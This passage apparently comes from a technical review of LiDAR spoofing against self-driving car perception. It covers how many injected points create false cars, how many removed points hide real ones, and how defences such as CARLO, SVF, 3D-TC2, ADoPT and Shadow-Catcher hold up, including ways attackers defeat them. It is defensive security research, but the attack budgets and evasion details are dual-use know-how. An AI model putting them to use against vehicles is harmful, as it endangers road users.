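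The number of points a sensor puts on an object can depend more on where its channels point than on how many it has. Cui and colleagues found that an 80-channel and a 128-channel RoboSense sensor put nearly the same number of points on a car. Both sensors have 77 channels below the horizon, at almost identical angles, and the larger sensor's 48 extra channels all point above the horizon.

They therefore define the effective beam count as the number of channels whose angles fall within the height of the target. For a car, the 80-channel sensor has 43 such channels at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. If its channels were evenly spaced over the same vertical range, it would have 14, 7 and 4. The formula almost exactly matches the measured values if Δφ is 0.1°, the sensor's typical spacing near the horizon, but would be wrong by a factor of three with the average spacing.

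*LIBRE* (Carballo, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted and measured point counts for ten sensors, using flat targets about 0.8 by 1.2 metres at distances up to 180 metres. Velodyne's 128-channel sensor came very close to its prediction. The 64-channel Ouster OS1-64 lost points rapidly within the first 20 metres, and beyond 35 metres it returned about as many as sensors with fewer channels. Ouster's 16-channel sensor returned fewer points than Velodyne's VLP-16, which also has 16 channels. Specifications can therefore give a first estimate of point density, but sensors with the same number of channels can differ.

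### Sensors sold in 2025 and 2026

Many newer automotive sensors face forwards and concentrate their points in a limited field of view. Hesai expected to begin large-scale production of its ATX in early 2025 (TenLinks, *Hesai Launches Long-Range ATX Lidar*). RoboSense's EM4 was in mass production for several car models by September 2025 (RoboticsTomorrow, *RoboSense EM Digital Platform Achieves Mass Production Across Entire Product Line*, 2025).

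The table compares these sensors with the two older ones. The specifications for the newer sensors come from the manufacturers' product pages (RoboSense's *EMX* and *EM4*, and Hesai's *ATX*) and from the online store where RoboSense sells the EM4. The last column applies the formula to the back of a car 20 metres away. For the older sensors, the steps assume ten rotations per second.

| Sensor | Channels | Angular steps, horizontal × vertical | Points per second | Calculated points on the car |
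|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 16 | 0.2° × 2° | 300,000 | 55 |
| Velodyne HDL-64E | 64 | 0.1728° × 0.33° | 1.3 million | 385 |
| RoboSense EMX | 192 | 0.08° × 0.1° | 2.88 million | 2,770 |
| Hesai ATX | up to 256 | 0.08° × 0.05° at finest | up to 3.84 million | up to 5,540 |
| RoboSense EM4, store version | not listed | 0.1° × 0.05° | up to 6 million | 4,430 |
| RoboSense EM4, stated maximum | 2,160 | about 0.06° × 0.0125° | 41.04 million | about 28,000 |

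The EMX produces about twice as many points a second as the HDL-64E but puts seven times as many on the car, because it does not scan the road behind its own vehicle. The count falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor with seven times the density gets the same count at about 2.7 times the distance. An EMX should therefore return roughly as many points from a car at 54 metres as an HDL-64E does at 20 metres.

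The ATX figure is a best case because the 0.05° step can apply to only part of the sensor's 20° vertical field of view. Its 256 channels are on average about 0.08° apart, and at that spacing the car would return about 3,500 points. Hesai has also published a lower specification for the ATX, with 1.2 million points a second and steps no finer than 0.1° in either direction. At that resolution, the car would return about 2,200 points.

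RoboSense's model names cover an even wider range of configurations. The EMX comes with 192, 256 or 384 channels, and the EM4 with anything from 520 to 2,160. The store version of the EM4 is listed at 6 million points a second, which is close to what 520 channels would produce with 0.1° horizontal steps at ten frames a second, and less than a sixth of the advertised maximum. The EMX also has a function called "Gaze" that can raise its horizontal resolution up to sixfold. Anyone estimating how many points a real car should return therefore needs to know the sensor's settings as well as its model name.

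## How many points it takes to create or hide an object

An attacker may be able to make a detector report a nonexistent car 5 to 8 metres ahead by injecting fewer than 100 points. Hiding a real car at that distance generally takes far more, because the attacker has to affect most of the roughly 2,000 points the car returns. The number needed in each case varies widely with the detector, its training data and its confidence threshold for reporting an object.

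### Why detectors accept a sparse car

Detectors have to recognise distant and partly hidden cars from few points. Sun and colleagues asked whether a detector would also report a car if the same few points appeared directly in front of the vehicle.

The researchers picked 100 KITTI scenes that each contained a partly hidden car. They moved each car's points, without adding any, to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN each detected all 100 cars in their new positions. In 99.5% of cases, the confidence score changed by less than 10%.

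They then did the same with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. An average KITTI car at that distance returns fewer than 100 points, less than a twentieth of the number at 5 to 8 metres. All three detectors again found every car, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 7.5%.

One partly hidden car fooled all three detectors with only 38 points, about 2% of what a fully visible car would return from its new position. The tests used points from real cars, so they do not show that any 38 points would work.

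Sun and colleagues think the detectors behave this way because their networks mostly combine information from neighbouring parts of the point cloud. A partly hidden car and the object hiding it may stand several metres apart, so a network can learn to draw a box around the car from its visible points without checking whether anything blocks the rest of the car.

The detectors also make little use of an object's location. The top-down map in Apollo 5.0 contains no location information, and PointRCNN measures coordinates from the centre of each candidate box. This usually helps, since a car has the same shape wherever it stands, but it also means that the detectors treat 40 points as equally plausible at 6 metres and at 50.

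### How success rises with the number of points

Sun and colleagues next measured how the number of points in a false car affected the attack's success rate. They inserted sets of 5 to 200 points into about 15,000 KITTI point clouds, again 5 to 8 metres ahead. With more than 60 points, the success rate passed 80% on all three detectors. It levelled off at about 85% beyond 80 points, so the remaining failures probably weren't caused by too few points.

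The arrangement of the points mattered as well as their number. False points recorded from a real VLP-16 without any chosen pattern often fooled Apollo 5.0 but not the other two detectors. Small distortions did less harm to the attack, which still succeeded around 70% of the time when the researchers stretched or shrank sets of 60 to 70 points by about 10 centimetres on average. Real spoofing errors within a frame are about the same size, but they move each point separately, which might distort the shape more.

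Sato and colleagues started with a complete false car and randomly discarded points until 200, 100, 50 or 10 remained. They tested five detectors trained on KITTI, and five versions of PointPillars trained on different driving data. Reducing the car to 100 points lowered the attack's success rate by only 3% on average. The rate fell substantially only at 10 points, and not for every detector. The versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, two other public collections of driving scenes, still detected the car every time at 10 points.

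That result supports the claim by Capraru and colleagues that 10 to 20 points can be enough, but the test favoured the attacker. Every point was exactly where the attacker wanted it, and any overlap between the detector's box and the false car counted as a success. The test also used only 15 scenes, with the false car between 0 and 14 metres from the front of the vehicle.

Most of these detectors date from 2021 or earlier, but Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested nine published between 2021 and 2026. They used the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives. In one set of tests, the false car stood still on the road while the vehicle approached to within 15 to 20 metres. With 100 to 200 points, the false car fooled the detectors in 14% to 23% of cases. With 300 to 500 points, the rates roughly doubled. Using 500 to 1,000 points added at most nine percentage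 points more, bringing the range to 32% to 54%.

The success rate therefore levelled off here too, but at several hundred points rather than 80. An average car in KITTI returns 405 points at 15 to 20 metres. Waymo uses a different sensor, so the comparison is rough, but success seems to stop rising quickly once the false car has about as many points as a real one.

These lower rates do not show that newer detectors are much safer. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the detector's box overlapped the false car by at least 70%, whereas Sun and colleagues required only a sufficiently confident detection at the target location. The false cars were also further away, and Waymo's data may make detectors harder to fool. Both teams inserted the points by computer, so neither measured how often an attack with a real laser would succeed.

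### What a camera changes

Many driving systems combine LiDAR with camera images, which should expose a false car on an empty stretch of road. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, using false cars of 10 to 200 points. The attack's success rate was generally below 5% against three of the four combined detectors they tested this way.

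Two of the three, Frustum PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet, first detect objects in the image and then examine the LiDAR points in that direction, so they do not search where the image shows no car. The third, AVOD, combines the two kinds of data inside the network. EPNet, the exception, was much easier to fool. But nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack, so it may be weak because it generally reports too many cars.

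A camera does not always help this much. One of the nine newer detectors, LoGoNet, also uses images, yet stationary false cars of 500 to 1,000 points fooled it in 37% of cases, compared with 32% for CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR alone. How a detector combines the two sensors seems to matter more than whether it has a camera.

Even the resistant detectors have a weakness, because a single camera cannot measure distance directly. If false points lie on the same line of sight as a real car, the image shows a car in that direction, and the detector may place it at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such cases with seven detectors, four of which used a camera. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 metres in front of the real car to 30 metres behind it.

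The estimated minimum is the smallest number of points that succeeded for each real car at any distance, averaged over cars at similar ranges. It excludes cars for which no attack worked. The average was below 20 for nearly all the detectors at every range. Occasionally 2 points were enough, and the success rate hardly rose beyond 60 points.

The average minimum of 20 points is a reasonable lower bound for testing a defence, but a poor predictor of how often 20 points would work in an attack. For each car, the researchers tried many positions and kept the best result, whereas a real attacker might get only one try. The average also excludes cars that resisted every attempt.

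In the same study, random clusters of points worked about as well as points shaped like a car. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that unarranged points rarely fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. The results may differ because these clusters lay in line with a real car rather than on open road. Either way, a defender cannot assume that an attacker needs precise control over the shape.

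In one example, 20 false points 7 metres behind a real car moved the detector's box away from the car, even though the car itself had 238 points. Some combined detectors accept only one object in each direction, so a false car can also hide the real one.

A camera therefore restricts where an attacker can place a false object more than it raises the number of points needed. This restriction matters in practice because the attacker needs a real object in the right direction. Hallyburton and colleagues kept both the laser and the sensor still in their physical test.

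False objects this small can also last more than one frame. In a simulated intersection, the researchers injected 65 points ten times over two seconds, each at a different distance. Eight of the ten injections passed both the detector and the tracking software, which was enough to create a false car that appeared to be heading for the vehicle. This was a single scene, but it suggests that tracking does not necessarily filter out false objects with few points.

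### How much of a real object has to disappear

To hide a real object, an attacker has to remove enough of its points that the detector no longer recognises it. Cao and colleagues simulated this on 100 cars and 100 pedestrians from KITTI that detectors had found with high confidence, at distances of 6 to 28 metres. They removed every point in a narrow sector centred on the object, then widened the sector one degree at a time.

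PointPillars and Apollo both lost objects before the attack had removed every point from all the objects in the sample. For cars, PointPillars' confidence fell below its threshold at 6° and Apollo's at 15°, while removing every point from all of them took 24°. For pedestrians, the corresponding angles were 2°, 3° and 8°.

The sector angles are a better measure of how wide an attack has to be than of what share of an object's points it has to remove. The 24° sector had to be wide enough for the nearest cars, but a car seen from behind at 20 metres spans only about 5°, so a 6° sector already covers all of it. The angles therefore don't show that PointPillars loses a car once a quarter of its points are gone.

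Adding a camera did not prevent the losses. The table shows the share of cars that three camera-LiDAR systems still detected under each system's usual overlap requirement.

| Width of the removed sector | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (no attack) | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| 6° | 37% | 43% | 15% |
| 12° | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 24° | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD had largely resisted isolated false cars, but they missed most real cars when the LiDAR points disappeared. The cars still appeared in the camera images, but these systems need LiDAR points to locate an object in three dimensions. Autoware runs a separate detector for each sensor and combines the results, but combining them fails when the LiDAR detector finds nothing that matches the image.

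The newer benchmark comes closer to measuring the share of points that matters. Zhang and colleagues removed points at random from wide sectors, at rates taken from road tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. With 98% of the points removed from a 40° sector, the nine detectors missed 79% to 97% of the targeted cars. With 90% removed from a 60° sector, they missed 50% to 77%.

An attack that removes most of an object's points may still fail if it leaves a few dozen behind. A car that normally returns 400 points would keep about 40 after a 90% loss and about 8 after a 98% loss. Detectors can often recognise a car from 40 points, as the injection tests also showed.

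Which points disappear also matters. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) tested attacks on PointPillars and SECOND, another detector that divides space into cells. With the same three degrees of azimuth, attacks on the parts of an object that most influence the detector hid 97% of pedestrians, while attacks centred on the object's middle hid about 74%. In a separate test on cars 5 to 8 metres away, altering 1,200 of the most influential points, about 60% of the points such a car normally returns, hid 91% of the cars.

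Distance makes removal easier as well. At about 25 metres, You and colleagues hid 94.5% of cars with five degrees of azimuth, far less than nearby cars required. They attribute this to distant cars having fewer points. Another, simpler reason is that five degrees cover 2.2 metres at that distance, more than the width of a car, so the attack could affect all the points on many of them.

Removing a nearby object usually takes many more points than injecting one. Sato and colleagues modelled a sensor that marks its pulses, which left the attacker able to control only about 100 randomly chosen points. Compared with an unprotected VLP-16, this lowered the average success rate by 3% for injection but by 63% for removal. The attacker could still create a car with 100 points, but a real car nearby returned many more than that, so removing 100 had little effect.

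At longer distances this advantage disappears. An average KITTI car returns only 73 points at 35 to 40 metres, so an attacker who controls 100 points in the right directions could affect all of them.

### Why resisting one attack makes the other easier

A detector that recognises a car from very few points can still find a real car after an attack has removed most of its points, but for the same reason it accepts false cars made of few points. A detector that requires more points rejects more false cars but also misses real ones more easily.

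Sato and colleagues found this pattern when they compared versions of PointPillars trained on different datasets. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes were the easiest to fool with false cars and among the hardest to hide real cars from. The versions trained on Waymo and Apollo data showed the reverse. The researchers suspect that the datasets balance false alarms against missed objects differently in difficult cases.

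Tests on newer detectors produced a similar split. The table gives attack success rates for stationary false cars and for removing 90% of the points in a 60° sector, so lower numbers mean better resistance.

| Detector | Frames used | Injection, 100–200 points | Injection, 500–1,000 points | Removal of 90% of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 16% | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 14% | 33% | 74% |
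| CenterFormer | 1 | 18% | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 20% | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, four frames | 4 | 18% | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, four frames | 4 | 19% | 46% | 53% |
| MSF, eight frames | 8 | 23% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 21% | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by their resistance to each kind of attack. Detectors that resisted one kind better tended to resist the other less, and one ranking accounted for 87% of the variation in the other. The relationship is strong but rests on nine detectors. The four that combine several frames are at one end of the range, so much of the pattern may come from that one design difference.

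More accurate detectors were generally easier to fool with false cars. Sun and colleagues had already found in 2020 that attacks on PointPillars and PointRCNN succeeded more often as the detectors became more accurate on ordinary scenes during training. Detectors score higher on ordinary accuracy tests when they find faint and half-hidden cars, but these tests contain no laser-made false cars, so they would not reveal the problem.

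Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors easier to fool. Developers give a detector more examples by copying the points of cars from some scenes and pasting them into others. The pasted cars may appear where a real car would look different or where something should hide them. A detector trained this way learns to classify such clusters of points as cars, which is close to what an attacker wants it to do.

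The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers added a memory to PHiM that tracks which parts of the scene should be occupied. The memory made removal slightly harder but raised the success rate of injection in five of the six test settings. They argue that errors building up over time are unlikely to explain the increase, which leaves the training method as the more likely cause. A more direct test would compare the same detector trained with and without the pasted cars.

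Retraining detectors on false cars has helped only a little. Sun and colleagues added 60-point false cars to the KITTI training scenes and retrained two detectors. The attack success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Retraining also reduced both detectors' accuracy by more than 10% on the hardest real objects, the distant or half-hidden cars that most resemble the false ones.

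A separate check for false objects can also make real objects easier to hide. Cao and colleagues added the occlusion check proposed by Sun and colleagues to PointPillars and repeated their removal attack. The average angle needed to hide a car fell from 8.77° to 7.98°, and for a pedestrian from 3.34° to 2.7°. When an attack had removed most of a real object's points, the check sometimes mistook the remaining points for a false object and discarded them. The effect is small, but it means a defence against injection also needs testing against removal.

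PTT resisted both kinds of attack slightly better than the eight-frame version of MSF, so the trade-off is not absolute. Better designs may improve resistance to both, although none of the nine detectors came close to resisting both well.

### Why a sensor has no single minimum

The minimum number of points depends on the particular detector, including its training data and threshold, as well as on the sensor. The sensor determines how many points a real object returns and where false ones can appear, while the detector determines how few points it will classify as a car.

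The success of a spoofing attack can depend more on the detector's training data than on its type. Sato and colleagues simulated false cars on five sensors that vary their firing times, which scatters the false points in distance. The average success rate ranged from 16% to 34% across five types of detector trained on KITTI, and from 10% with Apollo's data to 100% with nuScenes across five versions of PointPillars trained on different data. The researchers used ready-made versions from several software collections, so other settings may have differed, but the gap is large enough that training data probably explains much of it.

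A set of points that fools one detector may fail on another. Sun and colleagues took 20 false cars that earlier methods had tailored to Apollo 5.0 and tried them on PointPillars and PointRCNN, but none worked. Their own false cars, based on how real cars look when distant or half hidden, worked on all three detectors. A defence tested only against attacks tailored to another detector may therefore look stronger than it is.

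The minimum also depends on what counts as a detection. In the removal tests by Cao and colleagues, Frustum-ConvNet still detected 6% of cars under its usual overlap requirement after the widest attack. Averaged over a range of stricter and looser requirements, it detected 29%. In many of these cases, the detector still reported a car but put the box slightly in the wrong place. Whether that counts as a miss depends on what the vehicle uses the detection for, since even a badly placed box might be enough to make it brake.

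Developers can change the confidence threshold without retraining the detector, but lowering it to make real objects harder to hide also makes false ones easier to create. Cao and colleagues used the default thresholds of 0.1 for Apollo and 0.5 for cars in PointPillars. The lower threshold may partly explain why Apollo kept detecting cars until the removed sector reached 15°, although scores from different networks are not directly comparable.

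Raising the confidence threshold, even to 0.7, would not remove every false car. In the 2026 tests, most detectors gave scores above 0.7 to at least 20% of the false cars they reported.

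## Defences that look for physically impossible objects

Sun and colleagues proposed an occlusion check called CARLO, which looks for reported cars that too many laser pulses pass straight through. They also built a redesigned detector called SVF (sequential view fusion). Later defences look instead for objects that appear in one frame with no trace in earlier frames.

### CARLO's two tests

CARLO examines every box that the detector labels as a car. Its slow test measures how much of the box is provably empty. Each point in the cloud shows that a pulse travelled from the sensor to that place without hitting anything, so the line between them must be clear. The software divides the box into cells 25 centimetres across and treats them all as occupied at first. It then traces each pulse and marks every cell it crosses as empty. The empty share is:

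f = Σ FS(c) / |B|

B is the box and |B| is the number of cells in it. FS(c) is 1 if cell c is empty and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all the cells in the box.

A box 4 metres long, 1.75 metres wide and 1.5 metres high holds 16 × 7 × 6 = 672 cells. If the box contains a real car, most pulses stop at the car's near surface and the cells behind that surface stay marked as occupied. A few pulses pass over the boot or around the corners and might clear 67 cells, so f is about 0.1. If the box contains only 200 false points, the other pulses might clear 470 cells, so f is about 0.7. These cell counts are illustrative.

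Sun and colleagues calculated f for real cars in KITTI and for 600 computer-generated false ones. The two ranges did not overlap, even when the researchers allowed for boxes that fit the car imperfectly. They set the threshold halfway between the highest value for real cars and the lowest for false ones.

The slow test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, as long as a whole frame at ten frames a second. CARLO therefore starts with a fast test, which takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card. It considers the viewing cone, the wedge of space that starts at the sensor, widens to enclose the box and continues behind it. The test measures the share of points in the cone that lie behind the box:

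g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind)

Suppose the viewing cone contains 2,000 points. If the car is real, 1,900 might lie on it and 100 behind it, so g is 0.05. If an attacker fakes a car with 200 points, the other 1,800 would lie behind the box, so g is 0.9.

The fast test is less reliable. Once the researchers allowed for badly fitting boxes, the values of g for real and false cars overlapped, mainly because points from the road surface add noise. CARLO therefore uses two thresholds. It accepts a car if g is below the lower threshold and rejects it if g is above the upper one. If g is between the two, CARLO runs the slow test and decides by f.

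The combined check takes about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average. If the times add up, only about 3.5% of vehicles needed the slow test. The average could rise considerably in scenes with more doubtful cases.

### How well CARLO worked

The researchers tested CARLO on KITTI scenes with false cars of up to 200 points placed 5 to 8 metres ahead. The mean attack success rate fell from about 80% to about 5.5%. At the full 200 points, it fell from more than 95% to below 9.5%. The 95% figure seems inconsistent with the plateau of about 85% in their attack tests, though the 85% may be an average. The remaining attacks worked because the detector's box fitted the false car poorly, which made f and g look normal.

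CARLO seldom rejected real cars. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were false, and the real cars it did reject were all at least 40 metres away. It also made the detectors slightly more accurate on ordinary scenes by removing some of their own mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle.

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt CARLO from its description, since no code was available, and confirmed that it works well at 5 to 8 metres. But at 30 metres, attacks succeeded almost as often as without CARLO.

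CARLO also can't defend against removal attacks. It can reject a box but not add one, so when an attack removes all of an object's points, CARLO has nothing to check. Cao and colleagues found that complete removal succeeded every time, with or without CARLO.

An attacker can also make CARLO reject real cars by placing false points behind them, which raises g. Hallyburton and colleagues found that up to 200 such points could make it reject as many as 40% of real objects 50 metres away. A vehicle that relied entirely on CARLO would then ignore cars that its detector had correctly found.

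### Scoring points before detection

SVF changes the detector itself. It first arranges the points as the sensor recorded them, in a grid of horizontal and vertical angles. In this front view, a partly hidden car and the object hiding it appear next to each other, so a network can learn that the object causes the gaps in the car's points. The points of a sparse false car also appear scattered among background points, whereas a real car forms a solid patch.

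Giving a detector the front view as an extra input did not protect it. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two existing designs that combine views, MV3D and MVF, and attacks succeeded against them as often as against the original PointPillars. When the researchers blanked out the front view, the detectors' accuracy hardly changed, so the trained networks were barely using it.

SVF makes the detector rely more on the front view. A separate network scores each point in that view by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle, and an ordinary 3D detector then receives all the points with their scores attached. Blanking out the scores reduced accuracy much more than blanking out the front view did in the older designs.

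The table compares the two defences. Average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, combines how many real cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The figures are for KITTI's "moderate" category, which includes partly hidden cars.

| | No defence | CARLO | SVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate | about 80% | about 5.5% | about 2.3% |
| Success rate at 200 points | over 95% | below 9.5% | below 4.5% |
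| Average precision, PointPillars | 76.9% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| Average precision, PointRCNN | 78.6% | 78.6% | 76.6% |

SVF blocks more attacks than CARLO but lowers average precision by up to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the detector and category. Sun and colleagues think better training could recover the loss and say that the extra missed cars would not affect driving. *Shadow-Catcher* argues instead that a detector that misses more real objects may be more dangerous than one that sometimes reports false ones. SVF also requires retraining the detector, while developers can add CARLO to an existing one.

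### What the adaptive tests varied

A defence often looks stronger than it is when tested against an attack designed without knowledge of it. Sun and colleagues therefore ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how CARLO and SVF worked.

They reasoned that an attacker with 200 points could do little to reduce the empty space in a box. Their attack on CARLO instead tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would lower f, but it failed. The attack on SVF tried to raise the score that the front-view network gave to the false points. No false car reached an average score of 0.2, whereas real vehicles averaged about 0.73.

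Both attacks could change only the false car's direction and distance from the sensor. They moved the whole pattern of points and could not rearrange the points within it. Moving the whole pattern hardly changes the size of the box, so the attack Sun and colleagues designed was poorly suited to its purpose. They themselves attribute CARLO's success to this restriction.

The tests are good evidence that repositioning a fixed pattern does not defeat either defence, but weak evidence about attackers who have more freedom or can inject more points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed and that neither defence is guaranteed to work.

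### Where the point budget enters

CARLO works because an attacker with too few points cannot fill the surface of a car. Suppose that a real car would intercept n firings and the attacker controls k of them. If all the other pulses pass through and return from behind the box, then:

g ≈ (n − k) / n = 1 − k / n

The fast test therefore depends on the share of firings the attacker controls, not just the number of points. For a fully visible car 5 to 8 metres ahead in KITTI, n is about 2,000. An attacker with 200 points leaves g at about 0.9, which is easy to detect, but one with 1,500 points would lower it to about 0.25. The approximation ignores points from the road and pulses that never return, so the exact values would differ, but g falls steadily as the attacker injects more points.

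Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points matching the pattern of a real car, there would arguably be no way to tell the fake car from a real one at the level of the detection model. Their conference slides again give 1,500 points as an example of where both defences may fail. Researchers have since injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16, although controlling where the points appear is much harder on many newer sensors.

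For such cases, Sun and colleagues suggest that the vehicle make an emergency stop. That is sensible when the software cannot rule out a real car, but sudden braking is also one of the attacker's goals, and the defence would then have failed to prevent it.

The formula also helps explain why CARLO fails at longer distances. At 30 metres, the back of a car would return only about 170 points to KITTI's sensor. An attacker who can inject 200 points has enough to cover it, so the false car need not look emptier than a real one. Hallyburton and colleagues similarly note that the viewing cone narrows with distance and contains fewer points. A false car at 30 metres is less urgent than one at 6 metres, but the vehicle may start tracking it and brake before it gets close.

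### Why CARLO does not suit pedestrians

Sun and colleagues tested CARLO only on cars, because detectors were not yet accurate enough on pedestrians and cyclists. *Shadow-Catcher*, which presents a defence that checks the empty region behind an object, also reports tests of CARLO on pedestrians.

They first compared real pedestrians in KITTI with 200 false ones placed 6 metres ahead. The values of g overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8, so the fast test could not tell real pedestrians from false ones in that range. A pedestrian's viewing cone contains few points, so a little noise can change the ratio considerably. Gaps between a person's arms and legs probably add to the overlap, because pulses can also pass through the box around a real person.

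The slow test did no better. The researchers placed 60 recorded pedestrians 6 metres ahead, once with all their points and once thinned to 60 points. The detector accepted every thinned version as a pedestrian. f was 0 for most pedestrians in both versions, so the test could not distinguish the full versions from the thinned ones.

Size explains much of this. At CARLO's cell size, a box of 0.5 by 0.75 by 1.75 metres holds only 42 cells, compared with 672 in the example car, so a few dozen points can occupy much of it and leave little empty space to measure. Smaller cells might help, but an attacker would still need fewer points to fake a pedestrian than a car, since an average KITTI pedestrian returns only about 200 points even at 10 to 15 metres.

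### Checking an object against earlier frames

A real car does not normally appear suddenly a few metres ahead. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a defence, 3D-TC2, based on this fact.

One defence runs a motion predictor alongside the detector. The predictor uses the previous 20 frames to produce a top-down map of where objects should be now, labelling each cell as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. The defence lays each detected box over this map and finds the most common label inside it. If the detector reports a car where the map shows mostly background, the defence flags the detection as a possible attack.

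The researchers tested 3D-TC2 on 362 frames from nuScenes, adding one false object about 8 metres ahead in each. It flagged more than 98% of the false cars that had fooled the detector. It flagged only 57% of false pedestrians when the detector was PointPillars and 47% when it was SECOND, largely because the predictor was worse at recognising small objects.

For cyclists, the figures were 95% with PointPillars and 46% with SECOND. The 95% figure may be misleading. In unattacked frames, the predictor labelled only about 1% of the cells inside PointPillars' boxes for nearby cyclists as bicycle, so the check would probably flag many real cyclists too.

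You et al. report a speed of 41 frames a second, which would be fast enough for driving. That rate is consistent with using PointPillars but not SECOND, which alone takes 50 milliseconds a frame and would bring the total closer to 18 frames a second.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does not use detected boxes, because they often fit small objects badly. It estimates how each point moved over the last ten frames, with a rule that encourages the points of one object to move together. It uses those movements to predict where the old points should be now, and overlays them on the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters and deletes every cluster that contains an old point. Any sizeable cluster left over exists only in the new frame and may be false.

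Cho and colleagues compared the methods on nuScenes, whose sensor has 32 channels. Dense attacks used up to 200 points and sparse attacks up to 64. The table shows the share of attacked frames each method caught and the share of ordinary frames it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Dense car | Dense cyclist | Dense pedestrian | False alarms, dense test | Sparse car | False alarms, sparse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
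| CARLO | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 47.2% | 54.4% | 47.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 20.7% | 53.5% | 16.6% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% | 16.3% |
| ADoPT | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 4.5% | 85.4% | 9.3% |

CARLO performed little better than chance here, even on cars. This does not contradict its results on KITTI, because the tests differed. The sensor has half as many channels as KITTI's, so it puts fewer points on each car, and thresholds estimated on KITTI may not suit it. Cho and colleagues also counted whole frames rather than boxes, so one wrongly rejected car may be enough to cause a false alarm. CARLO's published success rate therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another sensor.

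ADoPT has the best overall results, but they are probably somewhat optimistic. Cho and colleagues used different clustering settings for dense and sparse attacks, but on the road the type of attack would not be known in advance. They also appear to have chosen those settings using the results they report. Even a false alarm rate of 4.5% is high for driving, because at ten frames a second it would mean a false alarm about every two seconds on average.

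Processing speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process a frame, during which a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 35 metres. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the original detection accuracy.

### What these checks assume about the past

Both methods mainly assume that the earlier frames are clean, and this assumption does not depend on the number of false points. A false car of 6,000 points can look solid and still be absent from earlier frames. You et al. assumed an attacker with at most 200 points, but their check does not rely on the false car being sparse. It may therefore remain useful even when attackers can inject enough points to defeat CARLO.

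ADoPT could miss a false object with too few points, because its settings require at least 17 neighbouring points to form a cluster in the dense test and 9 in the sparse one. Such an object would be less likely to fool the object detector, though. ADoPT can also miss a false object close to a real one, because the software may merge the two into the same cluster.

The clean-history assumption is plausible for the first attacked frame but weakens with every frame after that. Both methods look back about one second, while researchers have sustained removal attacks for much longer. Neither study tested a false object that persists. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes false cars that last for 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds, but they tested detectors rather than these two defences.

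Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points ADoPT finds in each frame before the frame enters the history. That could work if the check is fast and misses very little. But with a delay of 2.1 seconds, about 20 more frames would arrive before the software finished checking the first.

Detectors that combine several frames are still vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues simulated removing nearly all points from a 40° sector and tested a version of CenterPoint that uses four frames. The attack succeeded about 47% of the time when only the newest frame was affected, and about 90% when all four were. When the newest frame was clean but the other three were affected, success fell to about 15%. The detector relied mostly on the newest frame and made little use of earlier frames to check it.

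Real objects can also appear suddenly, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A history check that treated every such arrival as an attack could cause the vehicle to ignore a real pedestrian. You et al. recommend that the vehicle prioritise avoiding a collision when the check may be wrong. This limits the harm from false alarms, but an attacker can still cause some unnecessary braking.

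## The shadow check and the distance at which it stops working

A solid object stops the laser pulses that hit it, so the region behind it returns no points. *Shadow-Catcher* looks for this empty region, called a 3D shadow, behind every object the detector reports. The check needs only one frame and works with any detector. It is meant to cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars, because CARLO had struggled with small objects. It fails once an attacker controls about as many points as a real object would block. For an attacker who can inject 200 points, the paper puts that limit at 10 metres from the sensor.

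### How often real objects leave a shadow

To find out whether real objects reliably leave shadows, the researchers picked 120 KITTI scenes at random and marked the shadows by hand on a top-down map. They found shadows for 597 of the 607 labelled objects (98.3%). The exceptions were five cars, four pedestrians and a van. A shadow can be hard to assign when, for example, a person stands just in front of a vehicle, because the empty region could belong to either.

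The rate was lower for pedestrians, at 41 of 45. The sample is small, but people often stand close to cars and walls, and a pedestrian is the worst object for a check to reject by mistake.

A false object also leaves a partial shadow, because 200 false points can replace up to 200 true points from the scene behind them. The shadow check depends on the points that the attacker could not move.

### From a detected box to an expected shadow

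The software works out where the shadow should be from the detector's box. On a top-down map, it draws a line from the sensor through each corner of the box and keeps the two outermost lines as the sides of the shadow. Similar triangles give the length:

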